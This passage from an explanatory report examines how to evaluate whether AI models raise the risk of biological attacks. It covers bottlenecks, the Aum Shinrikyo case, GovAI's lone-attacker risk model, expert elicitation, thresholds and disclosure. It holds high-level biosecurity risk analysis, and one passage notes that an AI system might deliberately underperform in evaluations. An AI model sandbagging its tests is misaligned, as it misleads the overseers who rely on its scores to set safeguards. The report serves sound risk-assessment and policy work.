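Yet she is one of the stronger advocates of controls, for a different reason. Export controls force a covert programme to buy from several sources, and what it buys may not work together or suit its needs. The programme then has to do more research, which exposes gaps in its knowledge. So controls can be worthwhile even if they never make an attack impossible.

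Controls also have an advantage over the other barriers because a supplier's refusal to fill an order works equally well against a buyer with excellent technical advice and one with none. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* accordingly lists DNA order screening among the safeguards that could stop misuse after an AI system has given help. But the protection depends on how well people apply the controls. The same brief cites a June 2026 open letter still calling for mandatory screening, and warns that screening methods must keep adapting to new design techniques.

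Testing an AI model cannot show how often suppliers check their customers, so an evaluator who believes that materials are the bottleneck also needs evidence from regulators and companies. CSET's *AI and Biorisk* similarly warns that policy focused on AI alone may draw attention away from biosecurity gaps that predate AI.

### Operations, organization and intent

An attacker with a working weapon would still have to choose a target, avoid discovery and carry out a plan. Ackerman and colleagues want benchmarks to cover these steps. They report that frontier models gave large amounts of operational help in several of the group's earlier experiments. They cannot describe those experiments because of confidentiality and security concerns, so outsiders cannot judge the claim.

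The general record of terrorism gives some support to the view that operations are the real bottleneck. An opinion article from Breaking Defense (2026) names technical incompetence and poor logistics as major causes of failed attacks, though its subject is conventional weapons. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* adds that AI lets small groups do work that used to need more people, time and money. However, the Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, a review from May 2026, finds limited evidence that generative AI has significantly improved what terrorists can do. If operations are the bottleneck, AI could help attackers a great deal with them, but it does not seem to have done so yet.

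One argument is that few people with the skills to carry out a biological attack want to do so. The United States produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences a year, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. Steph Batalis of CSET told the publication that having the skills "doesn't necessarily translate to wanting to use a bioweapon".

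This is reassuring about biologists, but it may not hold if many more people have the skills, as GovAI's figures show. Its model of lone attackers assumes that about 0.3 in a million biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience would try to make a virus for an attack in a given year. The figure is 0.03 in a million for science and engineering graduates and 0.01 in a million for everyone else in the model.

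| Group | Number of people | Would try, per million per year | Expected number willing per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with doctorates | 150,000 | 0.3 | 0.045 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 0.03 | 0.6 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.01 | 2 |

The last column is a simple multiplication, not GovAI's own result. GovAI applies the rates only to people who could do the laboratory work, and the rates are rough judgements. But they show that a larger group can contain many more people willing to attack, even if each member is far less likely to be willing. Lack of skill would then be holding back most of those who want to attack, and a long record of peaceful biologists would be weak evidence about what happens once lack of skill no longer stops them.

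Ackerman and colleagues suggest that AI might also make people more willing to try. GovAI's scenario with highly capable AI doubles the rates for the two less-trained groups and leaves the biologists' rate unchanged.

### Why the two sides read Aum Shinrikyo differently

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese cult that released a nerve agent in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The two attacks killed 20 people and injured thousands. The cult had also tried to cause mass casualties with biological weapons but failed every time. Both sides in the debate often cite the cult because few other non-state groups have seriously attempted such attacks.

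Rosenau (2001) concludes in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* that mass-casualty biological attacks may be much harder than people often claim. The cult had impressive resources, dedicated staff and strong motivation, but still could not build a biological weapon capable of mass casualties. Rosenau also argues that cults may be especially unsuited to the work, because a paranoid and sometimes violent atmosphere discourages sound scientific judgement.

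The main source for the alarmed reading is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), a study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It draws on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the cult. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary who led the project, stressed the cult's persistence when he presented the findings. He compared the threat from such groups to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty but one is loaded (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, likewise concludes that repeated failure did not dissuade the cult. Steven Bucci of the Heritage Foundation went further in Security Debrief's *A Retrospective Look at Chem Bio Terrorism* (2011), attributing the cult's failure to do much more damage to luck and "strange internal dynamics".

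The two sides largely agree about what happened, but disagree about how much of it would happen again in another group. According to CNAS, senior members took part in the daily work but exaggerated the progress of their own projects to please the cult's leader. The police were remarkably lax, yet their occasional interventions made the cult shelve its programmes several times.

If Aum failed because its leaders were deluded, a better-run group might succeed. Ouagrham-Gormley thinks that much of the dysfunction comes from secrecy. A covert programme has to keep its members from talking freely to one another, so a person who could solve a problem may never hear of it. It also has to promote people for loyalty over competence. In the Hear This Idea interview, she gives the example of a dentist who ran one of the facilities in South Africa's weapons programme because the programme's head trusted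 him. If secrecy has this effect on any illegal group, Aum's failures are representative of what other groups would face.

Persistence, like retries in a staged model, helps a group more if it learns from each failure than if it keeps failing for the same reason. Aum seems to have done some of both, and one case can't show which is typical.

Even if the reassuring reading is correct about the past, AI could make it less accurate in the future. If AI lets a group work with fewer people, the group has fewer secrets to keep from its own members and less reason to choose loyalty over skill. But a leader who punishes bad news would still not hear any, because members would be afraid to pass on even an AI model's accurate warnings.

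### How the answer changes with the attacker and the weapon

Some of the disagreement disappears once people specify which attacker they mean. Ouagrham-Gormley herself says that an assessment should begin with what the attacker already knows. Terrorists with no training might face an impossibly steep learning curve, while civilian biologists start much further along. Former weapons scientists would need time to recover old skills, but they might find the work easier than either group.

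*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, points to experts from neighbouring disciplines, who may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. The information argument may be strongest for these experts. They already have laboratory experience and know how to check an answer, so the knowledge they lack is more likely to be something a model can put into words. A trial with complete beginners, like the one in 2025, would not detect this effect.

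A government can hire experts and build laboratories, so a lack of information or basic skill is unlikely to stop it for long. But the Soviet case shows that a state can spend years getting its own institutions to work together. Ouagrham-Gormley's argument about integration therefore applies to states as well as small groups, while SecureBio's reply about basic laboratory skills applies mainly to novices.

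The barriers also depend on the type of weapon. Ouagrham-Gormley counts two for nuclear weapons, material and expertise, and only expertise for biological weapons. But she thinks expertise with living organisms is unusually hard to acquire, because they are unpredictable and experience with one does not transfer well to another. She cites research suggesting that a civilian physicist needs five to ten years to become a weapons physicist. The Nth Country Experiment seems to conflict with this, since its physicists produced an apparently credible design within three years. The two findings are compatible if a design on paper requires much less than a weapons physicist's full expertise, which is another reason to keep design and production as separate stages.

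### When machines do the laboratory work

All of these positions could change if machines take over the laboratory work. Bench work depends partly on manual skill and a practised eye, whereas someone using a machine that follows a file of instructions mainly has to write those instructions correctly and interpret the results. AI models are much better at these tasks than at teaching manual skill, so automation turns a physical barrier into a largely informational one.

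The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, sees the danger in the combination of AI models, biological data and biotechnology manufacturing, which together can turn digital designs into physical products. The Frontier Model Forum expects that AI agents may soon be able to coordinate planning, specialized software and data interpretation across a whole project. It adds that laboratories that customers can operate remotely could lower barriers further. Much of the specialized software still needs an expert to run it, and RAND has begun testing whether agents change that.

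Ouagrham-Gormley replies that new machines solve some problems but create others that only a skilled user will notice. One of her former students found that even a standard machine for copying DNA automates only one step. Her argument was stronger when a person had to find every fault. An AI agent that reads the results and corrects the next run would take over part of that job, though evaluators still have to establish how reliably agents can do this with living material.

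Automation also creates a new place for controls, because whoever owns the machines can refuse jobs. Suppose an attacker completes stage B by hand 5% of the time. An automated facility completes B whenever it accepts a job and the instructions are correct, and an AI system raises the chance of correct instructions from 20% to 90%. If the facility accepts every job, information is the bottleneck, and the attacker's chance of completing B there rises by the same amount. If the facility's checks turn away 99 of every 100 harmful jobs, the checks become the bottleneck. The chance then rises only from 0.2% to 0.9%, and the attacker would do better by hand.

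Evaluators who label each stage by its type of barrier should therefore review the labels regularly. A written test that was weak evidence about a manual stage becomes much better evidence once a machine can do the manual work. The Frontier Model Forum also recommends testing agents together with the biological software they would use, since the combination may have abilities that neither shows alone.

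### What would change people's minds

A repeat of the 2025 trial with current models would test the information view most directly. If the AI group made far better plans but completed no more of the work, Brent and McKelvey's position would look much weaker. A large rise in the amount of work completed would count against Ouagrham-Gormley's position, though she could fairly reply that the trial left out teams and the later stages.

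As evidence, she wants researchers to watch scientists who use AI in real experiments and record what it helps with, what goes wrong and how the scientists fix it. She has also said she would worry more about a technology that made living organisms behave predictably.

An experiment could test her claim about teams. One laboratory would develop a demanding but safe procedure, and others would try to reproduce it. Some would receive only the written records, some would also have an AI model, and some would get a visit from the original team. If the laboratories with AI did as well as those with a visit, communal knowledge would be less of a barrier than she believes. To test SecureBio's position, beginners could be given a correct plan and several months to carry it out. If most of them still failed, basic laboratory skills would be harder to acquire than Jia and colleagues estimate.

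For materials, the most useful evidence would come from authorized audits of how reliably suppliers refuse orders they should refuse. The more often suppliers filled such orders, the weaker the case would be for treating controls as the main barrier, regardless of what AI models can do.

Evidence about intent is the hardest to collect, but some has begun to appear. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. Five cases cannot establish how common such requests are, and people may hide their location for reasons unrelated to an attack. Regular disclosures would be more informative, especially if they covered how many users a company had checked, what training the suspicious users seemed to have, and at which stage they asked for help.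 If most of the suspicious users were trained biologists, the profession's peaceful record would be less reassuring.

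## Turning stage results into a risk estimate and a decision

People who disagree about what holds attackers back can still use the same risk model by entering their own numbers and seeing how much the total risk estimate changes. A developer or regulator can then compare the total with a limit, although most of the inputs for biological attacks are still expert judgement.

### Six steps from a scenario to an estimate

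Murray and colleagues choose a scenario, build a model of it, estimate the risk without AI, pick key risk indicators, estimate how much AI adds, and combine the results into a total. Their model uses the earlier formula for expected harm, but splits the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes per year. The split is useful because an AI system can attract new attackers as well as let existing ones work faster.

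They estimate the baseline from historical rates, incident reports and case studies, and an expert in the field reviews each scenario. To test whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers, they sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the supporting reasons. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging for cybersecurity, but a biologist reviewing a stage that nobody has observed would have much less to check the numbers against.

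A benchmark qualifies as a key risk indicator if the best models still score well below the maximum, researchers widely accept it, and its tasks resemble the work in the scenario. For now, Murray and colleagues also want the benchmark to have a fairly small number of realistic tasks that they can rank by difficulty. This requirement would exclude most question sets used in biology.

The next step is to link benchmark results to risk. Suppose a benchmark has five tasks, ranked from easiest to hardest, and an AI system counts as able to do a task if it succeeds more than nine times in ten. Suppose also that attackers without AI complete stage B 10% of the time. Experts might judge that a system that can do the first three tasks would raise this to 20%, and one that can do all five would raise it to 40%. If a new model can do the first three tasks but not the fourth, the evaluator enters 20%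 for stage B.

Collecting such judgements in a structured way is called *expert elicitation*. Murray and colleagues follow the IDEA protocol, whose letters stand for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts answer alone, discuss their answers as a group, and then revise them. The organizers combine the revised answers. For each quantity, an expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and a level of confidence that the true value lies within that range.

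Building one risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and the threat, and such people are scarce. To save effort, the team does not estimate uplift for any step that attackers already complete more than 85% of the time. By the 1/p rule, even perfect help with such a step could raise the overall chance of success by at most 18%.

The team also had an AI model play five invented cybersecurity specialists. Its answers closely followed those of one of two human groups, but on a shared risk model its uplift estimates were lower than the humans'. Jackson and colleagues, reporting on a workshop of 22 experts, warn that this approach is circular because the systems producing the estimates resemble the ones being assessed.

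### Combining the ranges

Murray and colleagues combine the experts' ranges using *Monte Carlo simulation*. A computer picks a random value for each quantity, picking more likely values more often, and calculates the total. It repeats this many thousands of times. If 95% of the totals fall below a certain figure, the evaluator can report that figure as the upper end of the estimate.

Multiplying all the highest values would exaggerate the uncertainty. If three independent quantities could each be ten times higher or lower than the best guess, multiplying the extremes suggests that the product could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 either way. In a simulation with typical skewed distributions, the factor is only about 54, because all three quantities are rarely extreme in the same direction.

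However, the quantities may not be independent. Suppose one expert thinks attackers complete each of three stages 80% of the time, and another thinks 20%. Averaging their answers gives 50% per stage and 12.5% for the path. But the first expert's answers imply that the path succeeds 51% of the time and the second's imply 0.8%, for an average of 26%. Murray and colleagues avoid this mistake by taking all the values in each simulated run from a single expert.

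Their model also omits other links between quantities, such as the possibility that more people might attack if they thought success was likelier. If testers fail to draw out an AI system's full ability, or the system deliberately underperforms, every estimate that depends on its scores will be too low at the same time. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would outweigh any other uncertainty if it were modelled. They also acknowledge that their ranges probably understate the risk of rare but enormous losses, which is a serious limitation for mass-casualty attacks.

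### GovAI's model of lone attackers

GovAI's 2025 model, by Luca Righetti, is the most complete public example for biology. It estimates the chance that one person or a very small group causes a viral epidemic. It multiplies six parameters: the number of people with enough education and money to try, the share who could do the laboratory work, the share of those who could also manage everything else, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the deaths that follow.

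The AI scenario assumes two test results. In a three-month laboratory trial, AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a known virus by 10 percentage points. In a planning trial, graduates with AI write attack plans that expert judges score 7 out of 9 on average. The table shows the central values, with arrows where AI changes them.

| Parameter | Biologists with doctorates | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
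|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could do the laboratory work | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Could also manage the rest | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try, per million per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

An epidemic here means at least 10,000 deaths. The original's tables label the third row as people who would be "caught or otherwise stopped", but the numbers make sense only as success rates. The summary also gives 33% where the results tables give 26%.

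In the simulations, AI raises the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.05%, and deaths per year from 2,000 to 14,000. The 90% intervals for the yearly chance overlap a great deal, running from 0.02% to 1.4% without AI and from 0.15% to about 13% with it. GovAI estimates that if AI also helped attackers find new viruses, the yearly chance would be 1.3% and deaths would be 52,000 a year. All of these figures assume that nobody adds safeguards.

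### Which inputs carry the result

Only part of the sevenfold rise in risk comes from the trial results that define the scenario. The figures below, which differ slightly from the simulated ones, come from multiplying the central values and changing them one group at a time.

| Assumption added | Yearly chance of an epidemic | Share from biologists with doctorates |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.16% | 74% |
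| Graduates' laboratory success rises to 11% | 0.47% | 25% |
| The other two groups' laboratory success also rises | 0.69% | 35% |
| Willingness doubles in the two less-trained groups | 1.14% | 21% |

The laboratory result alone would roughly triple the risk. The rest of the increase comes from judgements about people outside the trial and about how AI affects motivation. These judgements are reasonable, but the trial would not test them, even if it produced exactly the specified result. The planning trial has no visible effect on the numbers because GovAI assumes that better operational help roughly cancels out the lower natural ability of the people who now get past the laboratory stage.

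Willingness to attack is the least certain input. Its 90% interval is 0.03 to 3 per million biologists a year. Public records are a poor guide because they often omit foiled or abandoned plots. For one poison, they show about 0.3 incidents a year in the United States, but some specialists told GovAI that the true number of people intending to use it was above ten.

The number of deaths is also very uncertain. Most of the historical studies that GovAI compared imply an average of 1 to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic, but a small chance of more than 100 million deaths accounts for much of that average. Without those extreme cases, the average falls to between 0.4 and 1.1 million.

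Better tests of AI can do little to reduce the uncertainty about willingness or deaths. Suppose the estimates of willingness and deaths could each be wrong by a factor of ten either way, and the estimate of laboratory success by a factor of three. The total could then be wrong by a factor of about 31, and a perfect laboratory trial would reduce that only to 26. The trial would help much more in estimating the ratio between the risk with AI and the risk without it, because deaths and any unchanged willingness affect both figures equally.

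The risk also depends on how long attackers persist, though the model accounts for this only indirectly. GovAI estimates that of the attackers willing to spend at least one month, 32% would spend three months, 8% a year and 4% two years. An AI system that helped only the most patient people would therefore add little risk, and a trial could overstate the risk if it kept participants working longer than most attackers would.

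As a partial check, the 2025 laboratory trial found no gain of the kind GovAI's scenario requires, although it tested older AI models and was too small to rule one out. In the group without AI, 6.6% completed the core tasks, compared with 1% for graduates in the risk model. The two rates are not equivalent, but the starting rate matters because a 10-percentage-point gain would multiply success by 11 from 1%, but only by about 2.5 from 6.6%.

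### The reviewers' lower figures

Six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, reviewed the model. Their median estimate for the yearly chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% (90% interval 0.01% to 1%) to 0.6% (90% interval 0.1% to 3.3%). Their estimates of deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000 a year.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reviewers had read a draft with GovAI's own numbers and reasoning. Group medians also hide disagreement, because some reviewers gave 90% intervals for the same parameter that did not overlap. In an earlier, larger survey, answers about whether a suitable virus design already exists fell into two clusters, so a single figure between them would represent neither group's view.

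The difference between 8,000 and 14,000 deaths can change a decision. GovAI values each death at about $8.75 million, so its estimate of 12,000 additional deaths a year comes to roughly $100 billion, which it counts as "severe harm" under OpenAI's framework. By the same method, the reviewers' estimate of 6,000 additional deaths comes to about $53 billion. Neither figure includes illness or economic disruption.

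Comparing these figures to a limit on expected harm raises another problem, because GovAI calls them expected deaths but they are medians of the simulated results. Expected harm is an average, which a few simulations with enormous death tolls can pull far above the median. If the results follow a typical skewed distribution (a log-normal one), the published intervals imply an average about four times the median. A regulator who adopted a limit would need to specify whether it applies to the average or the median.

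### Why biology has no usable threshold yet

Anterola and colleagues wanted a minimum threshold that every company could share and an outsider could audit. For cyberattacks, they propose that safeguards should start as soon as a model completes the 32-step corporate network test even once within a set text budget. They found no equivalent for biology, because no existing test combines room to measure improvement, wide acceptance outside one company, and coverage of the whole path to harm.

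| Indicator | Can still measure improvement? | Widely validated? | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Yes | Yes | Mainly enhancement |
| OpenAI's long written questions on biological threats | No | Yes | Ideation |
| Anthropic's test of biological sequence design | Yes | Only partly | Enhancement |
| Anthropic's trials with experts | Not a benchmark | Only partly | Nearly the whole path, on paper |

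Anthropic's trials come closest, but other organizations cannot replicate them. The early results also show that a cut-off can be unreliable. Claude Opus 4 improved participants' scores by a factor of 1.82, and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just below the factor of two Anthropic chose in advance as a warning sign. Testers then judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than its predecessor. Anterola and colleagues note that the trials were small and reported without confidence intervals, so the differences could be noise.

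Expert elicitation could fill some of the gap, but nobody has published an exercise on biological threats that covers the full path, gives a probability for each stage, compares it with an explicit baseline, and has support from several companies. A group led by the research organization FAR.AI is working on one for the European Union.

In the meantime, Anterola and colleagues propose the threshold mentioned earlier, which would apply if AI roughly doubled an attacker's chance of success, mainly by helping with acquisition, formulation and delivery. The simulated increase "at the 90th percentile of simulated scenarios" would have to exceed a factor set in advance.

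The percentile needs a clearer definition. It most naturally means that a one-in-ten chance of a doubling is enough to cross the threshold. Weak evidence would then make the threshold easier to cross, because greater uncertainty raises the upper end of the estimate. For example, the pooled estimate from the 2025 trial put the uplift for the core laboratory tasks at 1.32, but its 90th percentile was just under 2. This rule is a sensible precaution, and it would reward developers for running larger studies. If the percentile instead meant that 90% of simulations must show a doubling, weak evidence would help the developer stay below the threshold.

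Beyond the lack of attack data and the dispute over alternative routes, Anterola and colleagues themselves raise two objections to the threshold. The estimates it needs do not exist yet, and it concerns mass-casualty attacks, whereas California's law covers incidents with just over 50 deaths. Because the threshold is a ratio, it also ignores how many people would attempt an attack.

### Are the numbers worth having?

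Murray and colleagues argue that numerical estimates let people compare AI with other dangers and set enforceable limits. American aviation rules, for example, allow fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. It is also easier for others to see when a numerical estimate is wrong. If a model predicts ten times more damage and none appears, the model needs revision, but almost any outcome is compatible with a prediction of a "significant" increase.

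Jackson and colleagues describe several difficulties with modeling catastrophic risk. Analysts cannot show that a model is accurate until catastrophes happen, and the model is meant to help prevent them. More detail can create "a false sense of accuracy" when the data are poor, and small changes in weak inputs can reverse the conclusion. Most models also leave out links between their inputs, and checking for them is laborious, since five inputs form 10 pairs and ten form 45. A set of scenarios covers only part of the danger, so the total may be a lower limit that readers mistake for a best estimate.

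These objections are strongest against using a single figure to declare an AI model safe, and weaker when the aim is to choose between safeguards. Two risk models may give very different estimates of the number of deaths even if, in both, blocking stage B prevents more deaths than blocking stage C. Jackson and colleagues therefore favour running several risk models with different assumptions. They note that a lower limit may be good enough for ranking safeguards, but that deciding whether a risk is tolerable may need an upper limit.

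Evaluators can also test parts of a risk model. Murray and colleagues want to publish predictions of trial results before the trials take place. In the 2025 laboratory trial, forecasters overestimated the share of novices who would finish, both with and without AI. A risk model that used their predictions would have made the same error, and its developers would have had a clear reason to correct it once they saw the results.

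The strongest argument for numerical risk estimates is that developers have to decide whether to release a model even without them. A company that releases a model after a qualitative assessment has still accepted some level of risk, but outsiders cannot tell what level it had in mind.

### How developers decide now

Companies have often added safeguards because they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. OpenAI did the same with GPT-5 that August, saying it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model had reached its High level. OpenAI also treated GPT-5.5 as High in April 2026. Google, however, judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its threshold for CBRN uplift.

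By April 2026, the wording of the thresholds had become a problem. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed even the lower of its two thresholds. It added that "many models already" gave significant help if the upper threshold was read literally, but that this reading did not match the risk it had in mind. Anthropic rewrote the upper threshold the following month. In June, it concluded that Claude Mythos 5 had crossed the lower threshold but not the upper one, and introduced protective measures for both kinds of risk.

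Precaution is the right response when testing the whole path would be unethical, but it leaves a lot to the company's discretion, especially at the upper threshold. A company needs evidence about nearly the whole path from design to deployment to conclude that a model has crossed that threshold, but it can conclude that the model has not by pointing to one stage where the evidence is missing or the model fell short. A company acting in good faith could keep doing this while the model improved at every other stage.

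One proposed remedy is to keep the current thresholds as red lines and add intermediate warning levels. Each level would be tied to a bottleneck and to something a company can measure, such as how long participants take to complete a trial or how much of the AI system's work a human has to correct. The company would say in advance what it will do at each level, and would have to justify not acting if a model reached one.

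In the earlier example, stages A, B and C had success probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.02, so the chance of completing the whole path was 0.9%. A company might promise to run a larger trial if AI raised C's probability to 0.05, and to adopt stronger safeguards if AI raised it to 0.2, so that it would act well before C became easy. The chance of completing the path would be 2.25% at the first level and 9% at the second.

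Warning levels depend on having identified the right bottleneck, and they would need revision when the bottleneck moved to another stage. A company could also choose measurements on which its models were unlikely to reach the warning levels. Outside review of the levels and a rule that missing evidence about a required stage is a reason for more testing rather than reassurance would both reduce that danger.

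### What the law requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign it to model and estimate systemic risks from their most advanced models. It calls for "state of the art" methods but does not define them, as Jackson and colleagues point out, and experts have not agreed on what they are. A company could plausibly use a detailed simulation or a much simpler analysis.

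California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models to assess catastrophic risks and publish how they will manage them. The law defines a risk as catastrophic if the model could materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act uses similar figures.

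These figures specify how severe an incident must be, but not how likely it can be before a company has to act. Anterola and colleagues add that SB 53 penalizes a developer only for failing to follow its own framework. A company can therefore comply by following weak thresholds, and would take on more legal risk by setting stricter ones. Common minimum thresholds would remove that disadvantage, but for biology someone first has to produce the missing evidence.

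### What readers need and what companies withhold

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, written after consultation with 23 experts, lists what a company should report alongside each benchmark score so that readers can judge the result. The company should name the threat model and state what score would have shown that a dangerous ability was present or absent. It should also describe the questions and how they were marked, the exact version of the AI model, and the safeguards active during the test, and report the number of runs, the margin of error and a human comparison.

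The most revealing items in *STREAM (ChemBio)* concern the company's reasoning. Under the standard, a company reports what evidence would overturn its conclusion and whether it committed to that before the test. It also reports how it expects its models to perform in the near future, how much time staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether they disagreed. A reader would be right to trust a reassuring conclusion less if staff had two days to reach it. The standard covers only the quality of the reporting, so a poor test can still meet it.

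Some of this information could help an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* therefore divides it among the public, trusted networks (such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers), and the few parties directly responsible for a model's safety.

| What a reader needs | Where the tiers generally place it |
|---|---|
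| The research question and general field | Public |
| The full threat model | Trusted networks, or mostly private for the gravest threats |
| Methods | Public in outline, with details for trusted networks |
| Participants' expertise and the study's limitations | Public |
| How testers enhanced the model's performance | Trusted networks, although many experts favour publication |
| Results | Public in summary, with detailed interpretation for trusted networks |
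| Specific weaknesses that attackers could exploit | Private, at least until the developer fixes them or a set period passes |

The public can therefore see many of the scores, but not the full threat model or the detailed reasoning that connects those scores to a risk. There is a strong case for keeping descriptions of methods secret, but a much weaker one for general stage names, the type of attacker and the probabilities. GovAI published all six of its parameters and an online calculator, and held back only some of the reasoning behind the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic. A company could do the same without publishing instructions for an attack.

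Some experts told the Frontier Model Forum that companies should disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. This is a good rule because outsiders have the most reason to check a reassuring claim, and details of a test the model failed are less likely to help an attacker. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, examine any details that must stay secret and publish a statement in the company's report. Jackson and colleagues add that an organization should not audit a model after providing services to its developer. They also report support for legally protecting companies that disclose a danger before they have a fix, since fear of a lawsuit gives a company a reason to stay silent.
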